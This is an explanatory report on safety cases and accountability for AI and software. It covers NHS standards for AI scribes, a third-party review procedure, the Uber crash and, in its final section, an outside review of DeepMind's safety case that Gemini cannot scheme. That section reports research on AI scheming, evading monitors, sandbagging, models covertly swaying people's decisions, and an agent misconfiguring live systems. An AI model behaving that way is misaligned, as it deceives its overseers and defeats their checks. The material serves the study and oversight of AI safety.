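| The note records an illness the patient only fears as a diagnosis | Error rates from tests with clinicians | Clinicians check every note; staff audit a sample |
| The scribe misunderstands a patient's accent or speech disorder | Accuracy for different kinds of speaker | Results for the clinic's own patients |
| The note doesn't reach the right patient's record | How the product connects to record systems | Tests of the connection to this hospital's system |
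| A user's instruction leads the scribe to suggest a treatment | Safeguards that keep the output within the intended use | Training, and rules on what users may ask for |

Most of these controls work only if a clinician reads the draft carefully, and the maker can't show that this happens. As an invented example, if the scribe makes a serious error in 20 of every 1,000 notes and clinicians catch 18 of them, two notes per thousand enter the record with a serious error. The maker can measure how often the scribe makes these errors, but only the hospital can find out how many its clinicians catch.

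The hospital also has a reason to hurry the clinicians. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, says that scribes can free up time for more appointments. A doctor who uses the saved time to see another patient can't also use it to check the note. The scribe guidance lists overreliance among the risks and says hospitals should collect and analyse their own monitoring data separately from the maker's.

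Even after the officer signs, the hospital's management decides whether to use the scribe, and the joint letter lists what boards and executives should check first. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers with their evidence, but it leaves all assurance and decisions to the local organisation. NHS England checks only that a supplier's submission is complete, and endorses none of the products. A pilot may last up to four months, and the supplier must still comply during it. The hospital may still be liable if a patient is harmed, though its contract can make the supplier share the cost.

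Many AI scribes will not be reviewed as medical devices. Under MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, which the regulator published on 29 July 2026, some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices, while those meant to support diagnosis or treatment are. The Royal College of Physicians objects in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that similar products could face different rules because of how their makers market them, and that responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and trusts. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, other critics say that doctors will have to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

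DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply whether or not a product is a medical device. For an AI scribe that is not regulated as a medical device, the two clinical safety officers may therefore be the main people who examine its safety before clinicians use it with patients.

### When the maker changes the model

DCB0129 requires the maker to keep managing risks after a product changes, and DCB0160 requires the hospital to assess the risks of an update. A hospital can do this only if it knows about the update, but scribes run on large language models, often on someone else's computers, and a new model may not change anything the user can see. The July 2026 letter tells boards to secure contractual rights to audit compliance and deal with new risks, "including at AI model update milestones".

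NHS England also wants hospitals to review any change in functionality, in case it turns the scribe into a medical device. That review could miss a new model that does the same job but makes different mistakes.

An update can invalidate the hospital's safety case even if it reduces the model's errors. For example, an update might halve the scribe's serious errors from 20 to 10 per 1,000 notes. If clinicians then read less carefully because they seldom find a mistake, and catch only half of the errors, five dangerous notes per 1,000 would enter the record, up from two. The maker's officer could truthfully sign a statement that the product had improved, while the hospital's officer would discover the problem only from the hospital's own audits. Before the first update, the two organisations should agree which changes require new tests and which require both officers to sign again.

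### How many tools have both safety cases

The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* advises hospitals not to adopt a technology that fails to meet the standards. No central body monitors whether they follow this advice, so Oskrochi's study used freedom-of-information requests, sent to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025.

By June, 204 of the organisations (85%) had replied, and 178 said how many digital tools they used. Those 178 reported 14,747 deployments in total, counting a product used by 50 hospitals as 50 deployments. Fewer organisations could say which safety cases they held.

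| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both the maker's and the organisation's | 17.3% |
| The maker's only | 8.7% |
| The organisation's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because each comes from a slightly different set of replies. At the median organisation, 25.6% of tools had both cases. The overall share is lower because organisations with many tools tended to have both cases for a smaller share of them. Thirteen organisations had both cases for every tool, and the largest of these had 50 tools.

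Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reported that more than 10,000 tools had no documented assurance. The study counted 5,982 and estimated the rest by assuming that the same share applied to the deployments without full data.

Some organisations volunteered reasons. One did not ask for the maker's safety case when it bought software because it believed suppliers "should provide this by default". It kept no record of whether they had. Another started its safety process only in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. Others thought the standards covered only software that directly manages care, such as electronic records or prescribing tools.

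Old systems account for part of the gap. A council of Clinical Safety Officers argued in 2024 that the risk is probably lower for systems that have run for years without trouble. People made the same argument about the Nimrod aircraft after 30 years of flying. Oskrochi responds by citing software faults that stayed hidden for years. An error in QRISK2, a calculator of heart disease risk, went undiscovered from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. The council may be right that old systems are safer on average, but years without reported trouble are weak evidence of safety when nobody would have traced the harm to the software.

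The figures have major limitations because the organisations reported on themselves and disagreed about what to count. One hospital trust reported three tools and another reported 1,115. The true share of tools with both cases is below 17.3% if many organisations left out minor tools with no paperwork, and higher if they had safety cases that they couldn't find. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025), for example, replied that it used 30 systems but held no validated data on how many had both reports. The study also left out general practice and social care, and did not measure how dangerous each tool was.

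The study also did not judge the quality of any safety case, so its method would have counted the Nimrod aircraft as fully assured despite its flawed safety case. Oskrochi reports that some organisations barely adapt a template, or adopt another organisation's case without tailoring it.

8fold Governance, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, accepts that the NHS applies the standards inconsistently but thinks the debate has focused too much on non-compliance. Researchers warned in a 2026 follow-up analysis that the government's plans for a digital NHS risk spreading harm "at an unprecedented scale", according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. They want more central assessment of products, but EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* notes that they would also keep local risk management, since some dangers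 depend on how a hospital sets up the software.

### The 2026 review

NHS England is revising both standards. It held 11 focus groups in 2025 with makers, care providers and safety officers, and all of them wanted the requirements to stay mandatory. They also said the current ways of securing compliance were too weak and that the standards did not cover AI adequately. A public consultation followed and closed on 11 September 2026.

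"Mandatory" is a little misleading at present. Oskrochi calls assurance a legal requirement, and NHS England says in its explainer that compliance is mandatory. But in the background paper to the consultation, NHS England says care organisations must "have regard to" the current versions of the standards. This duty normally lets an organisation depart from a standard if it has considered it and has a good reason. Most of the reasons in the study don't sound like considered grounds for departing from a standard.

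Since July 2025 the law has allowed NHS England to issue standards with which organisations "must comply", and since February 2026 it has allowed that duty to cover IT suppliers too. NHS England expects to use these powers for the revised standards. A legal duty will achieve little unless someone checks compliance, and the consultation asks only in general terms how to improve oversight.

It also asks whether to keep the Clinical Safety Officer role, whether the role needs a clearer definition, and whether experienced people without a clinical registration should be able to fill it. The question about AI is in the questionnaire's section on guidance. NHS England says changes to the binding requirements will probably come from a different section, so there may be advice on AI but no new obligations.

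### A licence at stake, and an employer

The officer's clinical background is the best feature of the scheme. A clinician knows that a missing allergy is worse than a misspelt street name, and that people rarely read notes closely at the end of a long clinic. DCB0129 and DCB0160 put someone with front-line experience in charge of the safety case, which the Nimrod project did not do.

Registration might also help the officer resist pressure from the employer. A professional body can end a doctor's career regardless of the hospital's views, which gives the doctor a reason to refuse a bad safety case and a respectable excuse for doing so. That reason is weaker when exposure is unlikely, and many of Gujarat's auditors were dishonest despite the threat of decertification. The current standards do not provide for audits of the quality of safety cases, so a careless signature may never be discovered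 unless a patient is harmed and someone traces the harm to the software.

A medical licence also doesn't show that its holder understands machine learning. The safety officer for an AI scribe can judge which errors would hurt patients, but judging whether the maker tested enough accents, or whether last year's results still apply to a new model, requires knowledge of statistics and language models. A clinician with 12 hours of safety training who signs the whole case for an AI scribe comes close to signing outside their competence, which American engineers are not allowed to do.

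NHS Scotland's *Roles and Responsibilities* sets out a sensible alternative, in which each clinical safety case has a lead Clinical Safety Officer and a lead clinical safety engineer. If each signed for the claims they understood, nobody would have to vouch for the whole case. England could do the same by adding an engineer who knows about AI. Replacing the clinician with the engineer would fill the gap in expertise but lose the clinician's experience and licence.

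A second employee would not make the signature independent, and officers are already short of time. Patient Safety Learning's *Digital clinical safety in the UK, an open and informed position* (2025) reports a survey in which officers complained that they had too little capacity and that colleagues didn't understand their role. In the study, James Paget University Hospitals reported having the equivalent of one full-time officer, and 29 systems for which the maker had a safety case but the trust did not.

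Hospitals' own officers could make review more independent by reading the makers' safety cases. But in about three-quarters of the deployments with data, the organisation had no record of the maker's case. Oskrochi proposes a central database of these cases, preferably public. An officer in one hospital could then find a fault that officers elsewhere had missed, and the maker would not control who read its case.

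## A responsibility matrix tested on two AI systems

England's clinical safety officers often sign for claims that no one person has the expertise to judge. Many organisations divide such work using a responsibility matrix like RACI. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a responsibility matrix as the basis of a procedure for reviewing AI systems, and tests the procedure on two systems that real organisations had developed. The researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, and their sponsors include PwC, an accounting firm that could profit if companies began to buy such reviews.

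The procedure uses a responsibility matrix, which sets out each group's role at each stage of the system's life, and an interview protocol, which lists what to ask each group. The reviewer then grades the organisation's practices with a "maturity matrix" and writes up the grades and recommendations in a standard report.

The report gives an opinion on how well an organisation built and runs a whole AI system. It isn't a safety case, because nobody has to define "safe enough" or argue that the system meets that level. Someone writing a safety case could still cite it as evidence that, for example, the organisation has tested its procedure for switching the system off.

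### Whom the reviewer questions about what

The matrix has a row for each of six groups and a column for each of five stages, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it in use. Leaders set goals and policy, designers turn a business need into a technical problem, and developers prepare the data and train the model. Deployers test the system beyond its training data and fit it into existing work. End-users act on its output, and "impacted communities" are the people it affects and their advocates.

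Kim and colleagues leave every cell of the matrix blank because the level of responsibility differs from system to system. They expect a few pairings of group and stage, such as developers during modelling, to involve a lot of responsibility in most projects, and they wrote more questions for those. This table shows where the interview protocol has questions for a particular group and stage.

| | Purpose and problem | Data | Modelling | Testing | Use and monitoring |
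|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Designers | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Developers | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Deployers | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| End-users | – | – | – | – | Yes |

Impacted communities get separate questions that don't belong to any stage, such as how the model could affect them.

Suppose a public agency fills in three rows for a tool that ranks applicants for housing. The entries are invented and use RACI's letters.

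| | Purpose and problem | Data | Modelling | Testing | Use and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | A | A | I | I | A |
| Developers | C | R | A, R | R | C |
| Caseworkers (end-users) | I | – | – | C | R |

The leaders' first A means that the reviewer should ask them whether they formally assessed the tool's value, which risks they weighed, and whether they considered doing the job without AI. Their last A means that the reviewer should also ask who monitors the tool and what would make them shut it down. The I under modelling means that the reviewer can save questions about the choice of model for the developers, who also have to explain how they chose their metrics and how the model performs for different groups of applicants.

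Because the caseworkers have an R in the last column, a reviewer can ask how they turn the model's output into a decision. Their I in the first column needs more care, because it means the leaders told them about the tool without asking for their views. A reviewer who skips the subject for that reason won't find out whether the caseworkers wanted the tool.

To guard against this, the protocol includes general questions for each stage, which the interviewers put to people whatever their role. The questions cover how the organisation assigned responsibility and how it should have done so, and a difference between the two answers may be a finding. Some participants suggested saving time by asking people less about stages they know less well. The time saved would not be worth it if reviewers could then no longer ask end-users about the decision to build the system.

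*HADA* (2025) fills in a RACI matrix for an AI tool that decides on loans. Business managers own the strategy, data scientists have technical responsibility, and software issues and logs the decisions. The paper presents this as one possible arrangement, since the right roles and entries depend on the organisation.

### How the grades add up

The maturity matrix divides the five stages into 41 subcategories, such as "monitoring" and "data availability". The reviewer grades each one from 1 ("Lagging") to 4 ("Industry-Leading"), once for the process and once for the outcome. For example, when grading the process of working out how a system will fit into existing business practices, the reviewer gives a team a 1 if it has not considered the matter and a 4 if it has an approved plan.

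The overall rating depends on the worst grade. A single "Lagging" subcategory gives the whole system the second-lowest of four ratings, "lack of compliance with baseline industry expectations". The lowest rating is for systems the reviewer could not examine properly. Ranking these systems last is a good rule because it means a company can't improve its rating by withholding records.

The rule also stops a company from offsetting a dangerous gap with good work elsewhere. But all the subcategories count equally, so a team that kept no record of its modelling decisions gets the same overall rating as one with no plan for responding when the model causes harm. Whoever writes a safety case would have to explain why either gap matters to the people at risk.

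### The two pilots

The first pilot concerned a tool for tagging business documents, which a private firm with more than 1,000 employees had abandoned before deploying it. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that leaders had pushed for the project partly to "show that they're doing something in the AI domain", with little evidence that it was technically feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the tool's intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for".

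The second tool was meant to help a public agency, also with more than 1,000 employees, allocate housing assistance. It was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people, three of them end-users. One end-user wanted concrete information about the model's downstream effects but found no way to get it.

Both projects had lost people. A leader of the tagging project had arrived after the decision to build the tool, and three successive teams had worked on the housing tool. A matrix that lists only job titles would not show this turnover, and the person who now holds a title may know nothing about the original decision.

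Job titles can also hide a lack of independence. Three people on the housing project were each designer, developer and deployer. A matrix with those roles in separate rows would seem to show one group checking another's work. The procedure's first step, naming the people in each role, would reveal the overlap.

Some end-users found the questions difficult. One said the questions were so far outside their usual way of thinking that they doubted their answers had helped. This end-user also doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all. The researchers interviewed nobody in need of housing, so they have not tested the last row of their matrix.

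The pilots show that structured interviews can uncover real problems, but they are weaker evidence that the framework was responsible. The tagging tool had already failed, which makes its faults easier to find, and the researchers used that pilot to design the maturity matrix and fill gaps in the questions. The housing pilot was therefore a fairer test. The researchers did not compare the results of either pilot with those of an experienced reviewer who asked questions without the framework. Kim and colleagues accept that such a reviewer might find similar problems, but argue that a standard procedure also makes systems comparable.

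They also didn't collect the data, performance results or documentation for either system, though half of the maturity matrix depends on this material. Under their own rules, a review without it should presumably get the lowest rating, for inadequate access.

### What the experts thought

The researchers also interviewed six people with experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. Three had worked at large financial companies, two were lawyers at a large carmaker, and one was a director of a non-profit. The researchers found them through contacts and referrals. The interviewees judged the framework from a short presentation, without using it.

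Most thought it was sound and easy for professionals to learn. One found it too general, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well, which would seriously limit its use on frontier models. Three wanted changes for organisations that build on another company's model, such as an extra role for "integrators". Three also thought reviewers could misapply it, for example because their skills and judgement differ.

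One of the carmaker's lawyers could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party review, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Kim and colleagues agree that companies currently lack incentives to take part. They suggest focusing reviews on the earliest stage, when they are cheapest and can still stop a bad project.

The paper describes its evidence as exploratory. Nobody has yet properly tested whether the framework works. That would take a randomised study over several years, in which organisations acted on the recommendations and researchers tracked whether their systems improved more than others.

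### What "third party" means here

Kim and colleagues call a reviewer a third party if they come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. An employee from another department would qualify, even one with the same boss as the developers. An employee who shares that boss would not meet ISO 26262's I2 grade, and ISO/IEC's vocabulary would class their work as a first-party review.

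The report template is stricter because it requires reviewers to state that they are independent of the organisation, which an employee couldn't honestly do. The template's wording should be the rule, since the paper's reason for third-party review is to avoid conflicts of interest.

Even an outside reviewer may have little freedom. CDT (2025), a digital rights group, suggests checking whether the developer or deployer controls which systems the reviewer examines, what questions the reviewer may ask, and how much of the findings becomes public. The matrix would not show these differences because it has no separate row for reviewers.

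### Four senses of "responsible"

Even a complete matrix deals with only one kind of responsibility. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, distinguish four, which they adapt from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart:

- Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position.
- Causal responsibility means having contributed to what happened.
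- Legal responsibility means liability to punishment, a court order or a claim for compensation.
- Moral responsibility, in their account, means being answerable: others can fairly ask for a justification. Someone with a good justification may deserve no blame.

RACI records role responsibility. Even its "accountable" entry doesn't establish who caused an accident or whom a court will punish. Software can have a task and cause harm, but on this account it can't be answerable or liable, so people must still answer for the loan decisions that *HADA* assigns to software.

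Ryan and colleagues apply the distinction to a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car's software kept reclassifying her. Each time, it erased the record of her path, so it could not predict where she was going. The car had limited ability to brake by itself and relied on a safety driver, who was distracted and intervened too late.

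Uber could have filled in a complete responsibility matrix for this test programme. Its engineers would analyse the risks and build the driving system, its managers would train and monitor the drivers, and the driver would watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table shows what happened with the other senses of responsibility.

| | Role | Causal contribution | Moral | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
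| Safety driver | Watch the road and take over | Intervened too late | Answerable | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Driving system | Warn of a collision | Warned too late | None possible | None possible |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Analyse risks, build the system, train and monitor drivers | Poor risk analysis and monitoring | Answerable | No criminal charge; settled the family's civil claim without admitting liability |

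The driver was negligent, and the accident report noted that Herzberg had crossed unlawfully, away from a crosswalk. But Uber had underestimated how far drivers come to trust automation, and it had not checked whether this driver was paying attention. A late warning then left the driver less time to react. These failures made her job harder but would not have changed her entry in a responsibility matrix. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out that she alone carried criminal liability. It calls someone in this position a "liability sink", because the person nearest the accident is often the easiest to sue or prosecute.

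Porter and colleagues propose four tests for whether a task is fairly assigned. The task should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. The safety driver's task was clear enough but less obviously achievable, because people find it hard to stay alert for hours while a machine does nearly all the driving.

Ryan and colleagues want safety engineers to look for such problems before an accident and include the results in the safety case. The engineers first draw a diagram of everyone's planned tasks. They then mark ways each task could fail, such as "late" or "insufficient", and trace the effect on other people. For the Uber car, they would have had to consider how a late warning would affect the driver.

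A second example is an AI tool that predicts complications of diabetes. Its developers trained it on records that clinic staff had kept for treating patients, so nobody was responsible for making them suitable for training AI. The records contained about 20 times as much data from less deprived patients as from more deprived ones. About 15% of values were missing for the more deprived group, compared with 5% for the less deprived group. The model could therefore be less accurate for more deprived patients. Ryan and colleagues add the task of compensating for this bias and assign it to the AI developer, who has the skills to do it.

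The clinician may still be blamed if the tool contributes to a wrong treatment, but now knows which patients not to trust it for. This seems more useful than the Uber analysis, where everyone already knew what had gone wrong. Ryan and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real safety case.

### A builder, a validator and a registry

The work can also be divided between separate organisations, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes three linked tools for this. Developers would use a builder, which assembles the safety case from risk assessments and test results and updates it after each round of design or testing. Government bodies or accredited third parties would use a validator to check that the case is complete and consistent, that the evidence is authentic, and that the safety controls still work. A registry would keep the validated versions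 so that oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes.

Under this plan, unlike a matrix inside one company, the developer could not validate its own case or quietly replace an old version with a more flattering one. But the plan still needs an approver, because accepting the remaining risk isn't the job of the builder, the validator or the registry. It also doesn't specify who would run the registry.

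Coordinating the parts could be difficult. If the builder revises the case after every test, the validator may approve a version that is already out of date. The paper also notes that many AI applications rely on a language model that another company can update without notice, so the developer may not know that its safety case has expired. The three-part scheme doesn't require the model's supplier to tell it. The experts' "integrator" might fill this gap, much as a development interface agreement does between carmakers and their suppliers.

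### What a matrix can't supply

A grid makes gaps easy to see. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts 226 published tools for responsible AI by the same six groups and a finer set of stages. Only 82 of the tools came with any evidence of testing. Of those, 78% addressed developers' work, 18% leaders' and 11% end-users'. None dealt with end-users when an organisation is deciding whether a system is worth building, which is the stage where the document-tagging project went wrong.

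A responsibility matrix can reveal only the gaps that its rows and columns cover. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends that a matrix show who owns tasks such as independent audit, redress for users and notification of regulators. Kim and colleagues' matrix has no column for any of these, though their maturity matrix covers regulatory compliance and audit trails.

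A responsibility matrix might have helped the Nimrod project, although it could not have made QinetiQ read the reports. To fill in the row for reviewing the safety case, the project's managers would have had to settle what QinetiQ's job was. They would also have noticed if two organisations each thought the other was doing the review.

The matrix also can't give people the authority, time or competence to do what it assigns to them, even if every row has a name in it. At Uber, according to research that Ryan and colleagues cite, staff felt pressure to deliver and had little power to raise safety concerns. NHS safety officers complain of too little capacity, and the Nimrod's safety manager lacked experience.

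A neat matrix may even put the people it names at legal risk. Ryan and colleagues note that lawyers can use a safety case after an accident to establish who had which duties. A safety officer who accepts an A in the matrix but cannot delay a release therefore takes on this risk and can do little to reduce it.

Porter and colleagues' four tests are a useful check before anyone accepts an entry in the matrix. In the example of the AI assistant, the biologist who attests to the capability claim should ask how many days they will have to read the red-team report, whether they can demand more tests, and whether they would lose future work by refusing to sign. If they have two days and can't demand more tests, the company should give them more time and the power to do so, or narrow the claim they sign.

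## The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

Kim and colleagues' procedure starts by asking people how they built a system, whereas a reviewer of a safety case starts from the argument and must check whether it holds. A detailed public example of such a review covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google DeepMind.

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It contains a safety case about scheming, which is when an AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In April 2026 Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers had little contact with DeepMind apart from some clarification from Phuong about what the top claim meant.

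### DeepMind's argument

The safety case argues that the model isn't good enough at scheming to do serious damage that way.

- Top claim: the model, as deployed inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned (had the wrong aims).
  - What harm would take: the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and using them. The reason for the stealth threshold is that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and AI will get oversight at least as strong.
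  - What the model lacks: at least one of these abilities. Evidence: it did worse than people on five tests of stealth, and it failed a set of eleven tests of situational awareness.

The argument treats both abilities as necessary, so it would still work if the model had only one of them. DeepMind expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months.

### Assurance 2.0

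The reviewers used a method from *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) for making safety cases more rigorous. Under this method, each step should be deductive wherever possible, which means that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. This usually requires an extra "side claim". For example, if a model would need stealth for every route to harm that the author considered, the author must also show that there are no other routes.

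A reviewer then looks for defeaters. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as a test of an older version. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The author can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. Barrett had earlier applied this method to a different AI safety case in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which considers the claim that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day. Decision-makers might accept a residual doubt there if monitoring would still catch every attack, but sometimes a little late.

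The method also has a test for how much a piece of evidence is worth. Evidence *e* supports a claim *c* strongly only if it would be much less likely were the claim false. One measure of this is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)),

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The measure is near 0 for worthless evidence and near 1 for very strong evidence.

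Suppose a model fails a stealth test (the numbers here are invented). The probability of failure is 0.9 if the model can't do tasks of that kind and 0.2 if it can, so the measure is 0.64. The broader claim is that the model lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. The probability of failure may again be 0.9 if this claim is true, but perhaps 0.6 if it is false, because a stealthy model might find the test unfamiliar or fail on purpose. The same test result then gives a measure of only 0.2. Barrett and colleagues gave their ratings in words because such probabilities are subjective and the tests overlapped.

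A reviewer can also write a counter-case, an argument that the top claim is false or unproven. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team write it. A counter-case is easier to make than a safety case, because one strong defeater is enough.

### From the first reading to the counter-cases

The reviewers began by reading the safety case separately and writing down their doubts. Together, these notes listed many of the faults that the team later documented, and members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more of them. At the end, the team reread the notes and found points it had never followed up. One was that the safety case covers whether the model is able to scheme but not whether it is inclined to. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* has since measured inclination and found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios.

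The reviewers next considered the purpose and scope of the case. They thought of more than a dozen purposes it might have, from supporting a release to heading off regulation, and couldn't tell which was right. They found no definition of severe harm, so they defined it as more than $1 billion in damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

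DeepMind had also not described the system in any detail. The reviewers drew up a model of it with 11 parts, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who can stop it. DeepMind had mostly tested the language model alone. But a prompt or a stored memory can give the model information about its situation, and software that chains many harmless-looking steps can make the model stealthier than it was in the test.

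The team then worked out how severe harm could happen. A misaligned model could cause it directly or weaken the safeguards that would restrain a later model. Staff could also gradually stop understanding work they had handed to AI, or mistakenly give an AI agent too much access. In one scenario, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live system, a colleague approves the change, and Google's cloud service fails for hospitals and airlines. The agent could cause this failure without stealth or situational awareness, so the top claim could be false even if all of DeepMind's test results were correct.

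Two reviewers checked the logic by taking separate branches of the argument and then criticising each other's work. They listed about 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted about half of them, for example that its human baselines were few and noisy. An important new one is that a model might do severe harm with only stealth or only situational awareness. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could get the information it needs from a prompt. DeepMind would therefore have to show that the model lacks both abilities.

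DeepMind called its own defeaters important but expected the case to hold anyway, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. By the standards of Assurance 2.0, this leaves the case unfinished. DeepMind was candid about the defeaters, though, and some scoring methods would give a safety case a lower score for such candor. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that compares the number of resolved defeaters with the total, so DeepMind would have got a better-looking score by listing fewer.

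The reviewers also read the sources that DeepMind cited. DeepMind cited two papers for the claim that harm requires situational awareness, but one of them also discusses failures that don't require it. For the claim about human employees, DeepMind promised "threat modelling and examples" but supplied only a short paragraph of reasoning.

They then rated how strongly the test results supported each claim.

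| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests depended on the model discovering that it couldn't finish its task without editing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as roughly three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they gave the most weight to one on covering up sabotage and one on evading an automated monitor.

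The reviewers finished by writing three counter-cases. In the first, they argue that the tests can't establish that a model is incapable of scheming, partly because DeepMind did nothing to rule out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They add that safety-critical industries often have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, which, like the AI assistant's threshold, is far too low to establish by testing alone. In the second, they object to the reliance on human oversight, because models in DeepMind's own tests swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. In the third, they argue that test results are insufficient without evidence about the company, such as how it controls updates and who can veto a release.

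### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The stealth threshold depends on DeepMind's claim that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers cite cases in which employees did cause such harm. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a botched software change at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

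Both were accidents, but they are relevant to a safety case about deliberate sabotage because a saboteur could make the same change and call it a mistake. That would take access to the right system and a plausible excuse, but much less stealth than the most skilled humans have.

Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. They also mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid his bets behind fictitious trades. That case is closer to scheming. It supports the reviewers' argument because oversight failed, but it also weakens the argument because the trader needed some stealth.

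DeepMind could weaken its claim from "cannot" to "very rarely". It would then have to say how rarely, and account for the fact that copies of one model may do the work of thousands of employees and would all share the same flaw.

### Confirmation bias

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they took from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes her as probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she shares Haddon-Cave's worry that authors who set out to prove safety look only for supporting evidence, and adds that they can always find some. She proposes to stop certifying systems on the basis of such arguments. She overstates her case when she writes that the Nimrod inquiry blamed the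 crash primarily on the use of safety cases, because Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have prevented it.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject the criticism that engineers write them only at the end of a project, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible.

An outside reviewer is only a partial remedy. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) warns that reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors. This is a good reason for reviewers to form their own opinions first, and Barrett and colleagues recommend that they identify the risks, the weakest claims and the remaining doubts before reading the developer's views or hearing from each other. QinetiQ did the reverse with the Nimrod when it accepted BAE's account of its own work.

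A reviewer who wants to find flaws in a safety case can be biased too, since nearly every argument about a complicated system has gaps. Someone other than the author and the reviewer therefore has to decide which gaps matter. In most companies that would be the approver, who may have an interest in launching the product.

### Who signs, and what reviewers need

Barrett and colleagues want the organisation, rather than named employees, to be the author of any safety case it uses for a deployment decision. The organisation takes responsibility for the release, and people find it easier to give and receive harsh criticism when it isn't aimed at a colleague. This is sensible for the document as a whole, but removing every name would be a mistake. An expert's attestation is worth something only if a particular person is accountable for it, and Haddon-Cave wanted a named duty holder for the same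 reason. The company could be the author, while the experts sign their own claims and a named executive accepts the risk.

Leveson's views on audits also partly conflict with having a team of outsiders try to prove a company wrong. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she warns that outside audit firms may go easy on a company to keep its business. She prefers process experts from other parts of the same organisation, and wants the people being audited to take part. Barrett and colleagues seek some of the same benefit by asking for a "no-blame" culture and several rounds of challenge and reply.

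The six reviewers managed only one round of review, which took about four person-months, or roughly three weeks of full-time work each. By comparison, Lundteigen describes a typical assessment of industrial safety systems as taking one or two people about a week. The team knew about system safety, machine learning, AI testing and governance, though some members had never worked on a safety case.

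A regulator would find it hard to staff such reviews. According to Leveson's post on offshore oil, Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She doubted that enough people could do the job well, and said she couldn't herself.

Much of the reviewers' time went on reconstructing things that DeepMind could have told them. They want developers to hand over:

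- the argument itself, with the decision it supports, the version of the model, and the claims the developer thinks are weakest;
- a description of the whole system and its setting, including who has access and who can shut it down;
- a log of hazards, a target for acceptable risk, and an explanation of why any remaining risk is acceptable;
- the full design of each test, including prompts, tools, pass marks and any steps against sandbagging;
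- the changes that would make the case invalid, and the date when it expires.

They would also like reviewers to run tests themselves, or at least see logs and examples of failures. When a developer must keep material secret, it should say that the material exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers if possible.

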